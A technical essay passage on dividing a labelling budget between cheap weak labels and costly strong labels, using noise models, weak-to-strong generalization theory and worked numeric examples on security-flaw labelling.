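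The exchange rate also changes if the strong labels contain errors. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) cites a survey of five experts in which no two agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. If the diagnoses were yes-or-no and the errors independent, 65% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 77% of the time. Such a label is worth 0.3 of a perfect one, or about two labels with 70% accuracy, so it isn't worth ten times the price of one of those weaker labels.

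If all errors were random, the same type of label would be better value at every budget, once the student had the few labels it needs to get started. Mallen and Belrose found that the better type changed with the budget. By this rule, their 70% accurate weak labels for exam questions should have been 1.6 times better value than strong ones, but for GPT-4o-mini they weren't worth buying at all.

### One label each, or several?

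A buyer can also try to turn weak labels into stronger ones by collecting several for each example and taking a majority vote. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) illustrates the choice with a budget of 12,000 annotations, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. The next table applies the (1 − 2η)² rule to this choice, assuming that label errors are independent and unlabelled examples cost nothing.

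| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a vote of three | Value of 12,000 single labels, in strong labels | Value of 4,000 votes, in strong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 480 | 350 |
| 70% | 78% | 1,920 | 1,290 |
| 90% | 97% | 7,680 | 3,560 |

Voting does worse than labelling each example once in every row, and the gap is widest when the labels are good, because the second and third labels then mostly repeat the first. Voting also discards information by treating a 2–1 result the same as a 3–0 result. The gap is smaller in theory. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares labelling every example once with voting until the labels are almost certainly right. Both need a number of labels proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², but voting needs slightly more.

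Voting becomes attractive when the examples themselves cost money. Sheng and colleagues tested a case in which obtaining an example cost three times as much as labelling it. One example with five labels then cost eight units, the same as two examples with one label each. If the labels are 60% accurate, a vote of five is 68% accurate and worth 0.13 of a strong label, while the two single labels are together worth 0.08. Voting also did better in the experiment. On 12 datasets with labels simulated at 60% accuracy, it beat single labels on 11 and tied on the other.

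In one of their tests, on a mushroom dataset with 60% accurate labels, adding labels to the same 100 examples improved the model more than labelling new ones, even though the new examples themselves were free. With 80% accurate labels and 50 examples, labelling new examples worked better. Sheng and colleagues explain that repeated labelling can work better once new examples no longer improve the model much. The (1 − 2η)² rule assumes a learner that makes the best possible use of noisy labels, which the decision trees in this study probably did not do.

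A better learning method can remove most of the need for repeated labels. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) first train a model on the raw labels, then estimate each worker's accuracy from how often that worker agrees with the model. They use these estimates to weight the possible answers for each example and train again, and two rounds were enough in their experiments.

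Labels are worth more when the buyer knows which workers are reliable. Suppose that half the workers are always right and the other half flip a coin. The labels are 75% accurate on average, so each is worth 0.25 of a strong label. If the buyer can tell the two groups apart, half of the labels are each worth one strong label and the rest are worth nothing, so the average is 0.5.

Khetan and colleagues show that with a fixed number of labels, labelling each example once is best if workers are at least 82.5% accurate. The threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, so it may be stricter than necessary. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, each simulated worker had a 20% chance of being perfect and otherwise guessed at random. Only about 28% of the labels were correct, but one label per photograph still gave the best model. An older method that judges workers by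 how often they agree with one another did better with five labels per photograph than with one.

*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) reports a compatible result for models that locate objects in images. With a limited annotation budget, repeated labels were justified only when the training method used the differences between annotators.

Khetan and colleagues also used real workers' labels from MS-COCO, a set of photographs of everyday objects, each labelled by about nine workers. The F1 score was 0.433 after a majority vote and 0.451 with their method, against 0.512 for a model trained on the final, checked annotations. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, combining nine labels per photograph should have removed most of them. The gap suggests that the workers often missed the same objects, which more votes from similar workers would not fix.

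### When mistakes follow a pattern

The harm done by labelling errors depends on how they are spread across different kinds of code. A contractor will make more errors on some kinds than on others, because some code is harder to judge. This does no lasting harm if the contractor is right more than half the time on every kind, because the correct label is then still the most common one for each kind, and a flexible student can learn it from enough labels. The rule that checks one file at a time usually mislabels flaws that span two files, so more of its labels only make the student more confident in the wrong answer.

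Kearns and Li proved a limit, covered by Diochnos, on learning when an adversary can replace some of the training examples with examples and labels of its own choice. If the adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) or more of the examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below ε. For a target error rate of 10%, that fraction is about 9%. When label errors are random, a learner can in principle recover even if 40% of its labels are wrong.

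The proof uses two kinds of example, one of which makes up 10% of the data. The adversary uses its whole share on the rare kind, always with the wrong label. When that share is about 9%, right and wrong labels for the rare kind are equally common, so no amount of data can show which is correct. A weak supervisor with a blind spot for one rare kind of flaw concentrates its errors in a similar way, although it isn't an adversary and usually can't choose which examples appear.

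### A model with systematic error

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how systematic error affects a labelling budget. In the model, the whole task is to estimate one number, such as the average severity of one kind of security flaw. Strong labels scatter around the true value with standard deviation σ_s. Weak labels scatter with standard deviation σ_w around a value that differs from the true value by b, the systematic error.

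The average of n_s strong labels has an expected squared error of σ_s²/n_s, which goes to zero as labels accumulate. The average of n_w weak labels has an expected squared error of b² + σ_w²/n_w, which never falls below b². The best way to combine two independent estimates of this kind is to weight each in inverse proportion to its expected squared error. The error R of the combination then satisfies

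1/R = n_s/σ_s² + n_w/(n_w·b² + σ_w²)

The right-hand side measures how much the buyer has learned. An extra dollar spent on strong labels always raises it by the same amount, 1/(c_s·σ_s²). An extra dollar spent on weak labels raises it by σ_w²/(c_w·(n_w·b² + σ_w²)²), which falls as n_w grows. The two are equal when the number of weak labels reaches

n_w* = (σ_w·σ_s·√(c_s/c_w) − σ_w²) / b²

The buyer should buy only weak labels up to this point, then only strong ones. If the formula gives a negative number, the buyer should skip weak labels.

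Suppose σ_w = σ_s = 1, b = 0.1, and a strong label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents. The stopping point is then (√10 − 1)/0.01, or about 216 weak labels, which cost $21.60. The table gives the expected squared error at four budgets.

| Budget | Only strong labels | Only weak labels | Best purchase | Weak share of spending in the best purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 100% |
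| $30 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 72% |
| $100 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.0068 | 22% |
| $1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.00096 | 2% |

At $100, strong labels alone and weak labels alone do about equally well, and the mixture cuts the error by roughly a third. At $1,000, the mixture cuts the error by less than 5% relative to strong labels alone. The benefit shrinks because, past the stopping point, the 216 weak labels always save the buyer the price of about 47 strong labels, which is a large share of a $100 budget but a very small share of a $1,000 one.

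In this model, the number of weak labels needed to match one strong label rises as more weak labels are collected. The first weak label is worth almost as much as a strong one, because b hardly matters when the random scatter is so large. By the 216th, it takes ten more weak labels to match one strong label, which equals the cost ratio. By the 1,000th, it takes about 120.

Even an unlimited supply of free weak labels can't be worth more than σ_s²/b² strong labels in total, which is 100 in this example. The limit would be 25 if b were 0.2, and 400 if b were 0.05. At the very high cost ratios for synthetic labels, this limit matters more than the price.

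The same model covers random errors. A weak label that is wrong at random with probability η behaves like one with σ_w = σ_s/(1 − 2η). Weak labels are then worth buying only if k(1 − 2η)² is greater than 1, which is the same test as before. With b still at 0.1 and a cost ratio of 10, the buyer should stop after about 239 weak labels if they are 90% accurate, stop after about 166 if they are 70% accurate, and buy none if they are 60% accurate.

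When weak labels get cheaper, it is worth buying more of them, but the total worth spending on them may fall. In the example, cutting the price from 10 cents to one cent raises the stopping point from 216 labels to 900 but lowers spending on them from $21.60 to $9. Once weak labels are very cheap, a further price cut hardly changes the best plan for the rest of the budget.

### Why weak spending might fall to zero

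The model reproduces the first two regimes that Mallen and Belrose observed, but not the third, in which it is best to buy only strong labels. In the model, the buyer still buys the same 216 weak labels at any larger budget, and they just become a smaller share of the spending.

Measurement may explain part of the difference. A reduction of a few per cent in squared error is too small to detect with three training runs per purchase, and a coarse search could easily miss it.

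Another possible reason is that the model gives each kind of label its ideal weight, which ordinary training doesn't do. If the buyer with $1,000 gave every label equal weight, adding the 216 weak labels would raise the error from 0.0010 to about 0.0012. With equal weights, the best number of weak labels would fall from about 80 at a budget of $100 to fewer than 50 at $1,000, though not to zero. Equal weighting could also explain why free weak labels did harm in the medical imaging study by Xu, James and Ryu.

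In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) analyse a closely related problem in which the weight does reach zero. They study how to combine plentiful data from one source with scarce data from the target, the setting where the model will be used. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on many people's email and then adapted to a new user who has marked only a few messages. The source data correspond to weak labels and the target data to strong ones.

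Their learner gives weight α to its error on the target data and 1 − α to its error on the source data. They prove an upper limit on its eventual error on the target. Leaving out the parts that don't depend on α, the limit is

f(α) = 2B·√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)·A

Here β is the share of the examples that come from the target, and A measures how much the source differs from the target. B is roughly √(d/m), where m is the total number of examples and d is the model's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity. The first term is the uncertainty from having limited data, and the second is the penalty for using data from the source instead of the target.

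If all the weight is on the target data, moving a small amount, x, to the source lowers the first term by about 2x·√(d/m_T), where m_T is the number of target examples, and raises the second by 2x·A. This helps only if √(d/m_T) is greater than A, which means m_T must be less than d/A². Above that number of target labels, the best weight for the source data is exactly zero, however many source examples there are.

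With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which are close to the values in Ben-David and colleagues' experiments, the threshold is about 3,130 target labels. They describe a second threshold for the amount of source data. When there is little source data, its best weight can also be zero, because it is too noisy to make up for its difference from the target data.

The researchers compared the theory with real data by training classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The target was clothing reviews, and the source reviews covered books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics. Adding clothing reviews raised the best weight to put on them, as the formula predicts. A more distant source raised the error. The threshold shouldn't be taken literally, because the researchers say they had far too little data for the formula to give meaningful error rates.

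The two models differ on whether the best weight for weak labels can be exactly zero. In the formula for f, the penalty is proportional to the weight on the source data, so even a tiny weight adds noticeable error. In the two-estimate model, the systematic error is squared. A 1% weight on the weak labels adds 1% of b to the estimate but only 0.01% of b² to the squared error, so a small enough weight always removes more error than it adds. The formula for f assumes that the two kinds of error combine in the worst possible way, while the two-estimate model describes average error on a much simpler task. Training a language model probably falls somewhere between them. Under both models, large budgets should go almost entirely to strong labels.

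### When the best ratio doesn't depend on the budget

Huang and Xu (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets*, describe a setting in which a buyer can find the best split in a small pilot and then scale it up. They study how to learn which features of an input best predict its label, using both correctly labelled examples and unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples cost less and make the estimate more accurate by showing how common each kind of input is.

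If C_ℓ and C_u are the prices of a labelled and an unlabelled example and r is the number of unlabelled examples per labelled one, the best r minimises

(C_ℓ + r·C_u)·ᾱ(r)

The first factor is the cost of one labelled example plus the unlabelled examples that accompany it. The second measures how slowly the estimate improves at ratio r, and it never rises as r increases. The total budget doesn't appear in the expression, so a buyer with ten times as much money should buy ten times as many of each.

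The result depends on both kinds of data being free of systematic error. Unlabelled examples contain less information than labelled ones, but they don't bias the estimate, so ten times as many of them are still useful. If the weak supervisor is biased, the best ratio changes as the budget grows. In the two-estimate model, it falls from 2.8 weak labels per strong label at $100 to 0.2 at $1,000. A ratio that works well in a small-budget pilot will therefore include too many weak labels for a large budget.

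Huang and Xu prove this result only for large datasets where the remaining error is already small. In simulations, they confirmed the formula for the error but did not test any split of a budget.

### The size of the systematic error is unknown

A buyer has to know b to use the stopping point, but can't learn it from the weak labels. If the errors were random, a perfect student would disagree with a fraction η of the labels, where η is the error rate, so the lowest disagreement any student could reach on a large set of labels would be a good estimate of η. This estimate fails when the errors are systematic, because a student that has learned the supervisor's mistakes will agree with the labels more often than a student that is right.

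Ben-David and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training a classifier to tell two kinds of input apart, which lets them estimate how much the inputs differ without any labels. That doesn't help when the weak and strong labels are for the same kind of input, such as code from the same project, because then only the labels differ, and measuring that difference takes strong labels. The researchers point out that with enough target labels to measure it accurately, nobody would need the source data.

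In the two-estimate model, the buyer needs about 400 strong labels to detect a systematic error of 0.1 at two standard errors, even with unlimited weak labels. But with 400 strong labels, the buyer would gain only about 11% from adding the best number of weak ones. Labelling the same examples both ways can reduce the number of strong labels needed if the two labels usually agree, but the buyer could still easily miss a rare blind spot in the weak labels.

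A wrong guess about b can cancel the benefit of mixing. Suppose the buyer with $100 believes b is 0.05 when it is really 0.1. The formula then gives 865 weak labels and about 13 strong ones, and the resulting error is 0.0103, slightly worse than buying only strong labels. If the buyer instead believes b is 0.2, the formula gives 54 weak labels and the error is 0.0083. This is worse than the 0.0068 from using the correct b, but still better than buying only strong labels. In this example, it is safer to overestimate the weak labels' bias than to underestimate it.

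*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) studies the same problem when the learner doesn't know how its source and target data are related. Even with enough source data to learn the source perfectly, the learner couldn't tell from that data alone how much weight to give it. But it can use the target data to choose a useful weight without knowing the ideal one.

The value of b also depends on the student, because b is the systematic error that remains in the student after training. A student that filters out some of its supervisor's mistakes has a smaller b than the labels do. Halving b quadruples the number of strong labels that a large supply of weak ones can replace, so the same weak labels can be worth far more to one model than to another.

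## What can weak labels teach, and what needs strong labels?

A student trained on weak labels copies the mistakes it can represent and filters out the rest. The mistakes it copies make up the systematic error b from the previous section.

### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose the supervisor scores the severity of two types of security flaw. The true severity is 3 for type A and 7 for type B. The supervisor scores flaws in long files 2 points too high and flaws in short files 2 points too low. It also scores every type B flaw 1 point too high. The student's features include the type of flaw but not the file length, so the student has to give all flaws of the same type the same score. If half the files are long, the score that best fits the weak labels is their average for each type.

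| Flaw | True severity | Weak label | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, short file | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Type A, long file | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Type B, short file | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Type B, long file | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The supervisor's average squared error is 4.5 and the student's is 0.5. The student can't represent the mistakes that depend on file length, so it filtered them out, but it copied the extra point on type B.

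The average squared difference between the student's scores and the weak labels is 4, exactly the amount by which the student improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this difference the misfit and prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where all three are average squared differences. The proof treats each set of scores as a point in space, with squared error as squared distance. Training moves the student to the point nearest the weak labels among all those it can reach. If the reachable points form a convex set, which means that the average of any two is also reachable, then the lines from the student to the weak labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

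The result requires convexity and a student that could represent the truth. Convexity holds when training adjusts only the network's last layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network. With a finite number of weak labels, the limit has extra terms. One of them shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

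A more flexible student can do worse. If the student in the example also had file length as an input, it would fit the weak labels with zero misfit, and its error would be 4.5, the same as the supervisor's. In the previous section's two-estimate model, a large supply of weak labels is equivalent to nine times as many strong labels when the squared bias is 0.5 as when it is 4.5.

A student that can't represent the truth also has an error of its own. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a student that finds the best linear fit, the total error is this error plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits. If the student's own best possible error were 5 instead of 0, the supervisor's mistakes would raise it to 5.5, which is worse than the supervisor's 4.5.

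Charikar and colleagues tested their result on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was a pretrained chemistry model and the supervisors were much smaller models. The students' gains closely followed the misfit. On one dataset with eight supervisors, the student with the smallest value of "supervisor's error minus misfit" was also the best student. However, the eight students' errors, which ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, were all 0.04 to 0.17 higher than that value, so the extra terms matter in practice. A buyer also needs strong labels to use this rule, because the supervisor's error is unknown without them.

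Disagreement between student and supervisor doesn't by itself show that the student is right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles so that the better model supervised the worse one, the disagreement (misfit) matched the accuracy lost. The same reversal happened when both models had little pretraining data, because the larger one learned worse features than the smaller one.

Experiments with language models also suggest that a student gains more when its mistakes differ from its supervisor's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracies. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because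 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%.

In one study, researchers trained student models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisor models of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students' gain from training had a correlation of −0.85 with the similarity between their mistakes and their supervisor's. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Dissimilar mistakes therefore seem to help, though less than the first figure suggests.

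Goel and colleagues also found signs that weak labels can add knowledge as well as elicit what the student already knows. They compared each weakly trained student with a copy trained on correct labels. The weakly trained student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, which fits elicitation. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, which suggests that the weak labels added some knowledge. Some of that 42.2% is probably chance, since two training runs of the same model often differ on borderline questions.

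This affects the ceiling used to calculate PGR. The weakly trained students reached 82.5% on average, and the copies trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. A student that answered correctly whenever either the copy or the supervisor did would reach 89.2%.

### Mistakes with correct neighbours

The severity example works because errors in the scores can average out. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different argument for labels such as "positive" and "negative". It is based on neighbours, which are examples that differ slightly from each other, such as two paraphrases of the same film review.

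Suppose a student gives most neighbouring reviews the same label. If one review has a wrong weak label and its neighbours have correct ones, the student can match the wrong label only by also getting the neighbours wrong. That would raise its training loss, so the student that best fits the weak labels gives that review the correct label.

Random mistakes are easy to correct in this way because most of their neighbours have correct labels. Mistakes made by the security rule that checks one file at a time are harder to correct. When the rule misses a flaw, it also misses nearly every variation of that flaw, so its mistakes are neighbours of one another and the student can copy them all without encountering conflicting labels.

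Lang and colleagues tested the argument on film reviews, using a very crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that converts text into numerical features. The last column shows how well the neighbours of correctly labelled reviews covered the mislabelled ones (higher is better).

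| Reviews that the rule labelled | Rule's error | Student's error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 11% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Truly positive | 33% | 35% | 0.50 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where coverage was high, but made slightly more mistakes than the rule on positive ones. These are the student's worst results over five training runs. A buyer deciding where strong labels are necessary needs to know about this difference, which overall accuracy would not have shown.

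The student also learned to classify reviews that the rule had left unlabelled because they contained neither word, or both equally often. Its error on these was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. A cheap rule can therefore be useful even if it covers only some of the examples.

These gains depend on the student's features. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match the rule perfectly and learn nothing about other reviews.

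### How many weak labels the student needs

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows with artificial data that a student with the right features still needs enough weak labels, and that even with plenty of them, it can lose its advantage by training too long.

Each of their examples contains noise and two signals, each easy or hard, that indicate the correct answer. The supervisor is a linear model that can learn only the easy signals, while the student is a small neural network that can learn both. 40% of examples have only easy signals, 30% have only hard ones and 30% have one of each. The supervisor is right on nearly all the examples with an easy signal and guesses on the rest, so it should be about 70% + 15% = 85% accurate. Its measured accuracy was 85.1%.

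The student can outperform the supervisor because of the examples with both signals. The supervisor labels these correctly by using the easy signal, and the student learns from those labels what the hard signal means. The student can then answer questions on which the supervisor was guessing.

The number of weak labels changed the result as follows:

| Weak labels | Fit to the weak labels | Accuracy on new examples |
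|---|---|---|
| 75 | Becomes perfect | Stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | Improves faster than accuracy on new examples | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | At first only as good as the supervisor's accuracy, then improves | Nearly perfect early on, then falls |

With 75 labels, the student mostly memorised noise. With 2,000, it still memorised noise but also learned the hard signal well enough to use it on new examples. With 20,000, it learned both signals before memorising the supervisor's mistakes, so at first its answers were better than its training labels.

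Longer training reversed that gain. Once the student fits the correct labels well, those labels contribute little to the loss, so the wrong ones have more influence on each update. The student then starts to unlearn the hard signal. Oh and colleagues proved the early gain but observed the later decline only in experiments.

They found a similar pattern with altered images of handwritten digits, where the student had to tell whether the digits were even or odd. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. The evidence is weak because the standard deviation over five runs was between 1.2 and 4 points.

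Every student in the digit test trained for the same 300 passes through its data, so the smaller gain with 2,500 labels doesn't show that a buyer should have bought only 1,000. Training for fewer passes might have worked better, but choosing when to stop requires strong labels.

### Features from weak labels, the last step from strong ones

Weak and strong labels can also do different jobs. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) first trains a model on m weak labels to learn useful features, then trains a second, usually smaller, predictor on n strong labels to turn those features into the final answer. The weak labels can be for an easier task, such as recognising whether a photograph shows a tree, when the final task is to tell a maple from an oak.

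For ordinary training on n strong labels, the usual guarantee is that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Here "error" means the excess over the best predictor of its kind. With enough weak labels, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and halving it takes only about twice as many strong labels. Leaving out constants and that factor, Robinson and colleagues' limit for weak labels that are categories is

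error ≤ 1/n + 1/√m

The first term comes from learning the last step, and the second from imperfect features. If m grows in proportion to n, the second term falls only as 1/√n and limits the overall rate. If m grows as n², both terms fall as 1/n, so a buyer who doubles the strong labels must quadruple the weak ones to maintain that rate. If the weak labels are continuous measurements instead of categories, m has to grow as n⁴.

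The 1/n rate for the last step requires the two tasks to be closely related, which the researchers express through the "central condition". Roughly, there must be a set of features that determines the weak label and also makes the strong label nearly certain. Bad predictors are then easy to detect, because one that is wrong on 1% of examples will make a clear mistake within about 100 strong labels. If even the best predictor were often wrong, distinguishing it from one with an error rate one percentage point higher would take on the order of 10,000 strong labels.

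A second assumption is that any two sets of features that give nearly the same weak labels are about equally good for the strong task. This fails for the one-file security rule. Features that include information about other files may predict the rule's labels no better than features that leave it out, but only the features that include it can detect a flaw that spans two files. Training on more of the rule's labels would not steer the student toward those features.

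In experiments on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the error fell at rates close to those in the theory. The weak labels came from a network with 90% accuracy, whose mistakes depended on the photograph. With n strong labels and no weak labels, the error fell as n to the power −0.46. When the number of weak labels grew as n², it fell as n to the power −0.97. Doubling the strong labels therefore cut the error by 27% in the first case and 49% in the second, where the number of weak labels also quadrupled.

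Robinson and colleagues didn't assign prices to the labels, and they left the question of how to divide a fixed budget for future work. Their formula can give a rough answer if all the missing constants are set to 1. The next table shows the result for strong labels at $1 and weak labels at 10 cents, alongside 1/√n for strong labels alone.

| Budget | Only strong labels | Best mixture | Weak share of spending in the mixture |
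|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 67% |
| $100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0011 | 87% |

The mixture is better at both budgets, but its error still falls roughly as one over the square root of the money spent. The faster 1/n rate applies to the number of strong labels, and achieving it requires a rapidly growing number of weak ones. If a strong label costs k times as much as a weak one, the mixture's advantage over strong labels alone approaches a factor of √k, or about 3.2 in this example.

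In Robinson and colleagues' theory, the weak share of spending rises with the budget, whereas it fell in the two-estimate model and in Mallen and Belrose's experiments. The theory assumes that weak labels affect only the features and that more weak labels always improve them. The student in Mallen and Belrose already had good features from pretraining, so it had less to learn from weak labels. For a pretrained language model, a falling weak share is therefore more plausible. A rising share may suit a task for which the student has no useful features yet, if it can learn them from weak labels.

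Weak labels can still improve a pretrained model's features somewhat, as the linear-probe test in the 2023 experiments showed.

### What a few strong labels can settle

Li and Cai show why the most accurate weak supervisor may not be the best choice. Accuracy counts all of a supervisor's mistakes, but only those the student inherits harm it. In a simulated set of supervisors, accuracy and value to the student had a rank correlation of 0.70 when the mistakes had no structure and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open how often the two rankings disagree in practice.

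Without strong labels, a buyer can't tell whether training on a supervisor's labels will help or harm, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are consistent with the same examples, the same answers from two supervisors and the same trained students. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 under one truth and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 under the other. Training on the second supervisor's labels has the opposite effect in each case.

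A few strong labels can tell the buyer, because they only have to settle how much to trust each supervisor. Suppose there are three supervisors, and the buyer trains one student on each supervisor's labels. The strong labels then determine the best weighted average of the three students. The weights add up to one, so there are two to fit. Li and Cai compare this method with using only the strong labels:

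error with weak supervisors = R + (σ² + R)·k/(n − k − 1)

error with strong labels alone ≥ σ²·d/n

Here n is the number of strong labels, k is now the number of weights to fit rather than the cost ratio, and σ² is the variance of the random error in a strong label. R is the error remaining with the best possible weights. The effective dimension d is roughly the number of separate quantities the student would otherwise have to learn from the strong labels.

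For example, if σ² = 1, k = 2, R = 0.05 and d = 30, the error with weak labels and 50 strong labels is 0.05 + 1.05 × 2/47, or about 0.095. With the 50 strong labels alone, it is at least 30/50, or 0.60.

| Strong labels | With three weak supervisors | Strong labels alone, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.095 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| 560 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.030 |

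Reaching an error of 0.095 with strong labels alone would take at least 317 of them, so the weak labels save at least 267 strong ones. At $1 per strong label, the weak labels are worth buying if all three sets together cost less than $267. If weak labels cost 10 cents each, $267 would buy up to 2,670 of them, which may or may not be enough to train the three students well.

The advantage ends near (30 − 2)/0.05 = 560 strong labels. Beyond that, the error of the weighted average can't fall much further, because no choice of weights removes the mistakes that all three students inherited, while strong labels alone have no such limit. The comparison uses the strong labels only to choose the weights, so a method that also trains on them could keep the advantage for longer.

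The figure of 560 assumes that d stays at 30, but d depends on the task and the number of labels. If a few quantities matter much more than the rest, a student can learn them from few strong labels. In one of Li and Cai's simulations of such a task, a well-tuned student trained only on strong labels outperformed the weak supervisors after a few dozen labels. All their experiments are synthetic and their main theory covers linear students with squared error, so nobody has yet shown that these numbers carry over to fine-tuning a language model.

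A small set of strong labels may also miss rare flaws. If a kind of flaw appears in 1% of the code, a random sample of 50 strong labels has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The buyer would then be choosing the weights without any evidence about that kind of flaw.

### Errors that more weak labels leave in place

In the severity example, the student still scores type B flaws 1 point too high even after an unlimited number of weak labels. Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the student does at least as well as its supervisor. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study whether a student can ever fully learn the truth from weak labels.

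They model a pretrained language model as a mixture of several ways of answering. A code reviewer, for example, could be strict and flag every unchecked input, or lenient and flag only flaws that an attacker could use. They assume that the strong student can answer well in each way but mixes them in the wrong proportions for the task. The weak supervisor has learned the right proportions but makes mistakes within each way.

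Standard training on the weak labels produces a compromise between these two sources. Both are biased, and in general no compromise eliminates the bias, however many examples there are. Somerstep and colleagues also analyse label refinement, in which the student gets some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and generates new labels to train on. This doesn't generally eliminate the bias either, because the student still gives some probability to the wrong ways of answering.

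They describe an idealised third procedure that does reach the truth by separating the right proportions from the weak supervisor's mistakes, so the data contains information that the standard methods fail to extract. However, they say the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

They also ran a small test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers. Label refinement also did worse than training on answers from a more capable model. Better filtering of weak labels might narrow that gap, but in their model a student trained in the standard way needs some labels without the supervisor's bias.

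The problem could get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the same is true of supervisors and students, future students will correct fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and weak labels from other models will replace fewer strong ones.

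That is still uncertain, because the comparison was between models of similar accuracy, and a weak supervisor is normally much less accurate than its student could be. The training results are also correlations. Nobody knows how to make a model's mistakes less similar to another's without changing its abilities, so a clean experiment is difficult. For now, if two supervisors are equally accurate and cost the same, the one whose mistakes overlap less with the student's is probably the better choice.

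## How should the two kinds of label be combined in training?

Once the buyer has both sets of labels, the student can train on one set after the other, or on both together with equal or unequal weight. The buyer can also discard or repair some of the weak labels first. Several of these methods use extra correct labels, and the published comparisons mostly omit their cost.

### One set after the other, or both together

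Mallen and Belrose trained on the weak labels first and the strong ones second. In *Fidelity-Weighted Learning* (2017), Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues compared that order with joint training, both for ranking documents for a search query and for classifying sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The weak labels came from a standard word-matching formula for search and from a list of positive and negative words for sentiment. In joint training, the student alternated between weak and strong examples and saw the strong ones repeatedly because there were far fewer of them.

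The search scores are mean average precision and the sentiment scores are F1, so higher is better for both. The last row shows the researchers' own method, described below.

| Training | Search, Robust04 | Search, ClueWeb | Sentiment, 2014 | Sentiment, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong labels only | 0.179 | 0.078 | 0.631 | 0.581 |
| Weak labels only | 0.270 | 0.130 | 0.672 | 0.561 |
| Alternating | 0.276 | 0.135 | 0.703 | 0.632 |
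| Weak, then strong | 0.281 | 0.135 | 0.708 | 0.644 |
| Fidelity-weighted | 0.312 | 0.147 | 0.747 | 0.683 |

Training on the weak labels first scored slightly higher than alternating between the two kinds on three datasets and about the same on the fourth, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Both ways of combining the labels beat using only one kind. The students were small networks that started with much less knowledge than a modern language model, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a large pretrained model.

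The order of training also affects how much weight each kind of label gets. Suppose the student only has to estimate one number and starts from the average of the weak labels. If each training step on the strong labels closes 10% of the remaining distance to their average, then after seven steps the estimate is 48% weak average and 52% strong average. More steps would put more weight on the strong labels, so choosing when to stop the second stage is partly choosing a weight.

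### How much weight the weak labels should get

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, study joint training with an explicit weight. Their surrogate data can be any cheap substitute for the real thing, such as reviews from another website or synthetic examples. In the terms used here, the student minimises

(1 − w)·(average loss on strong examples) + w·(average loss on weak examples)

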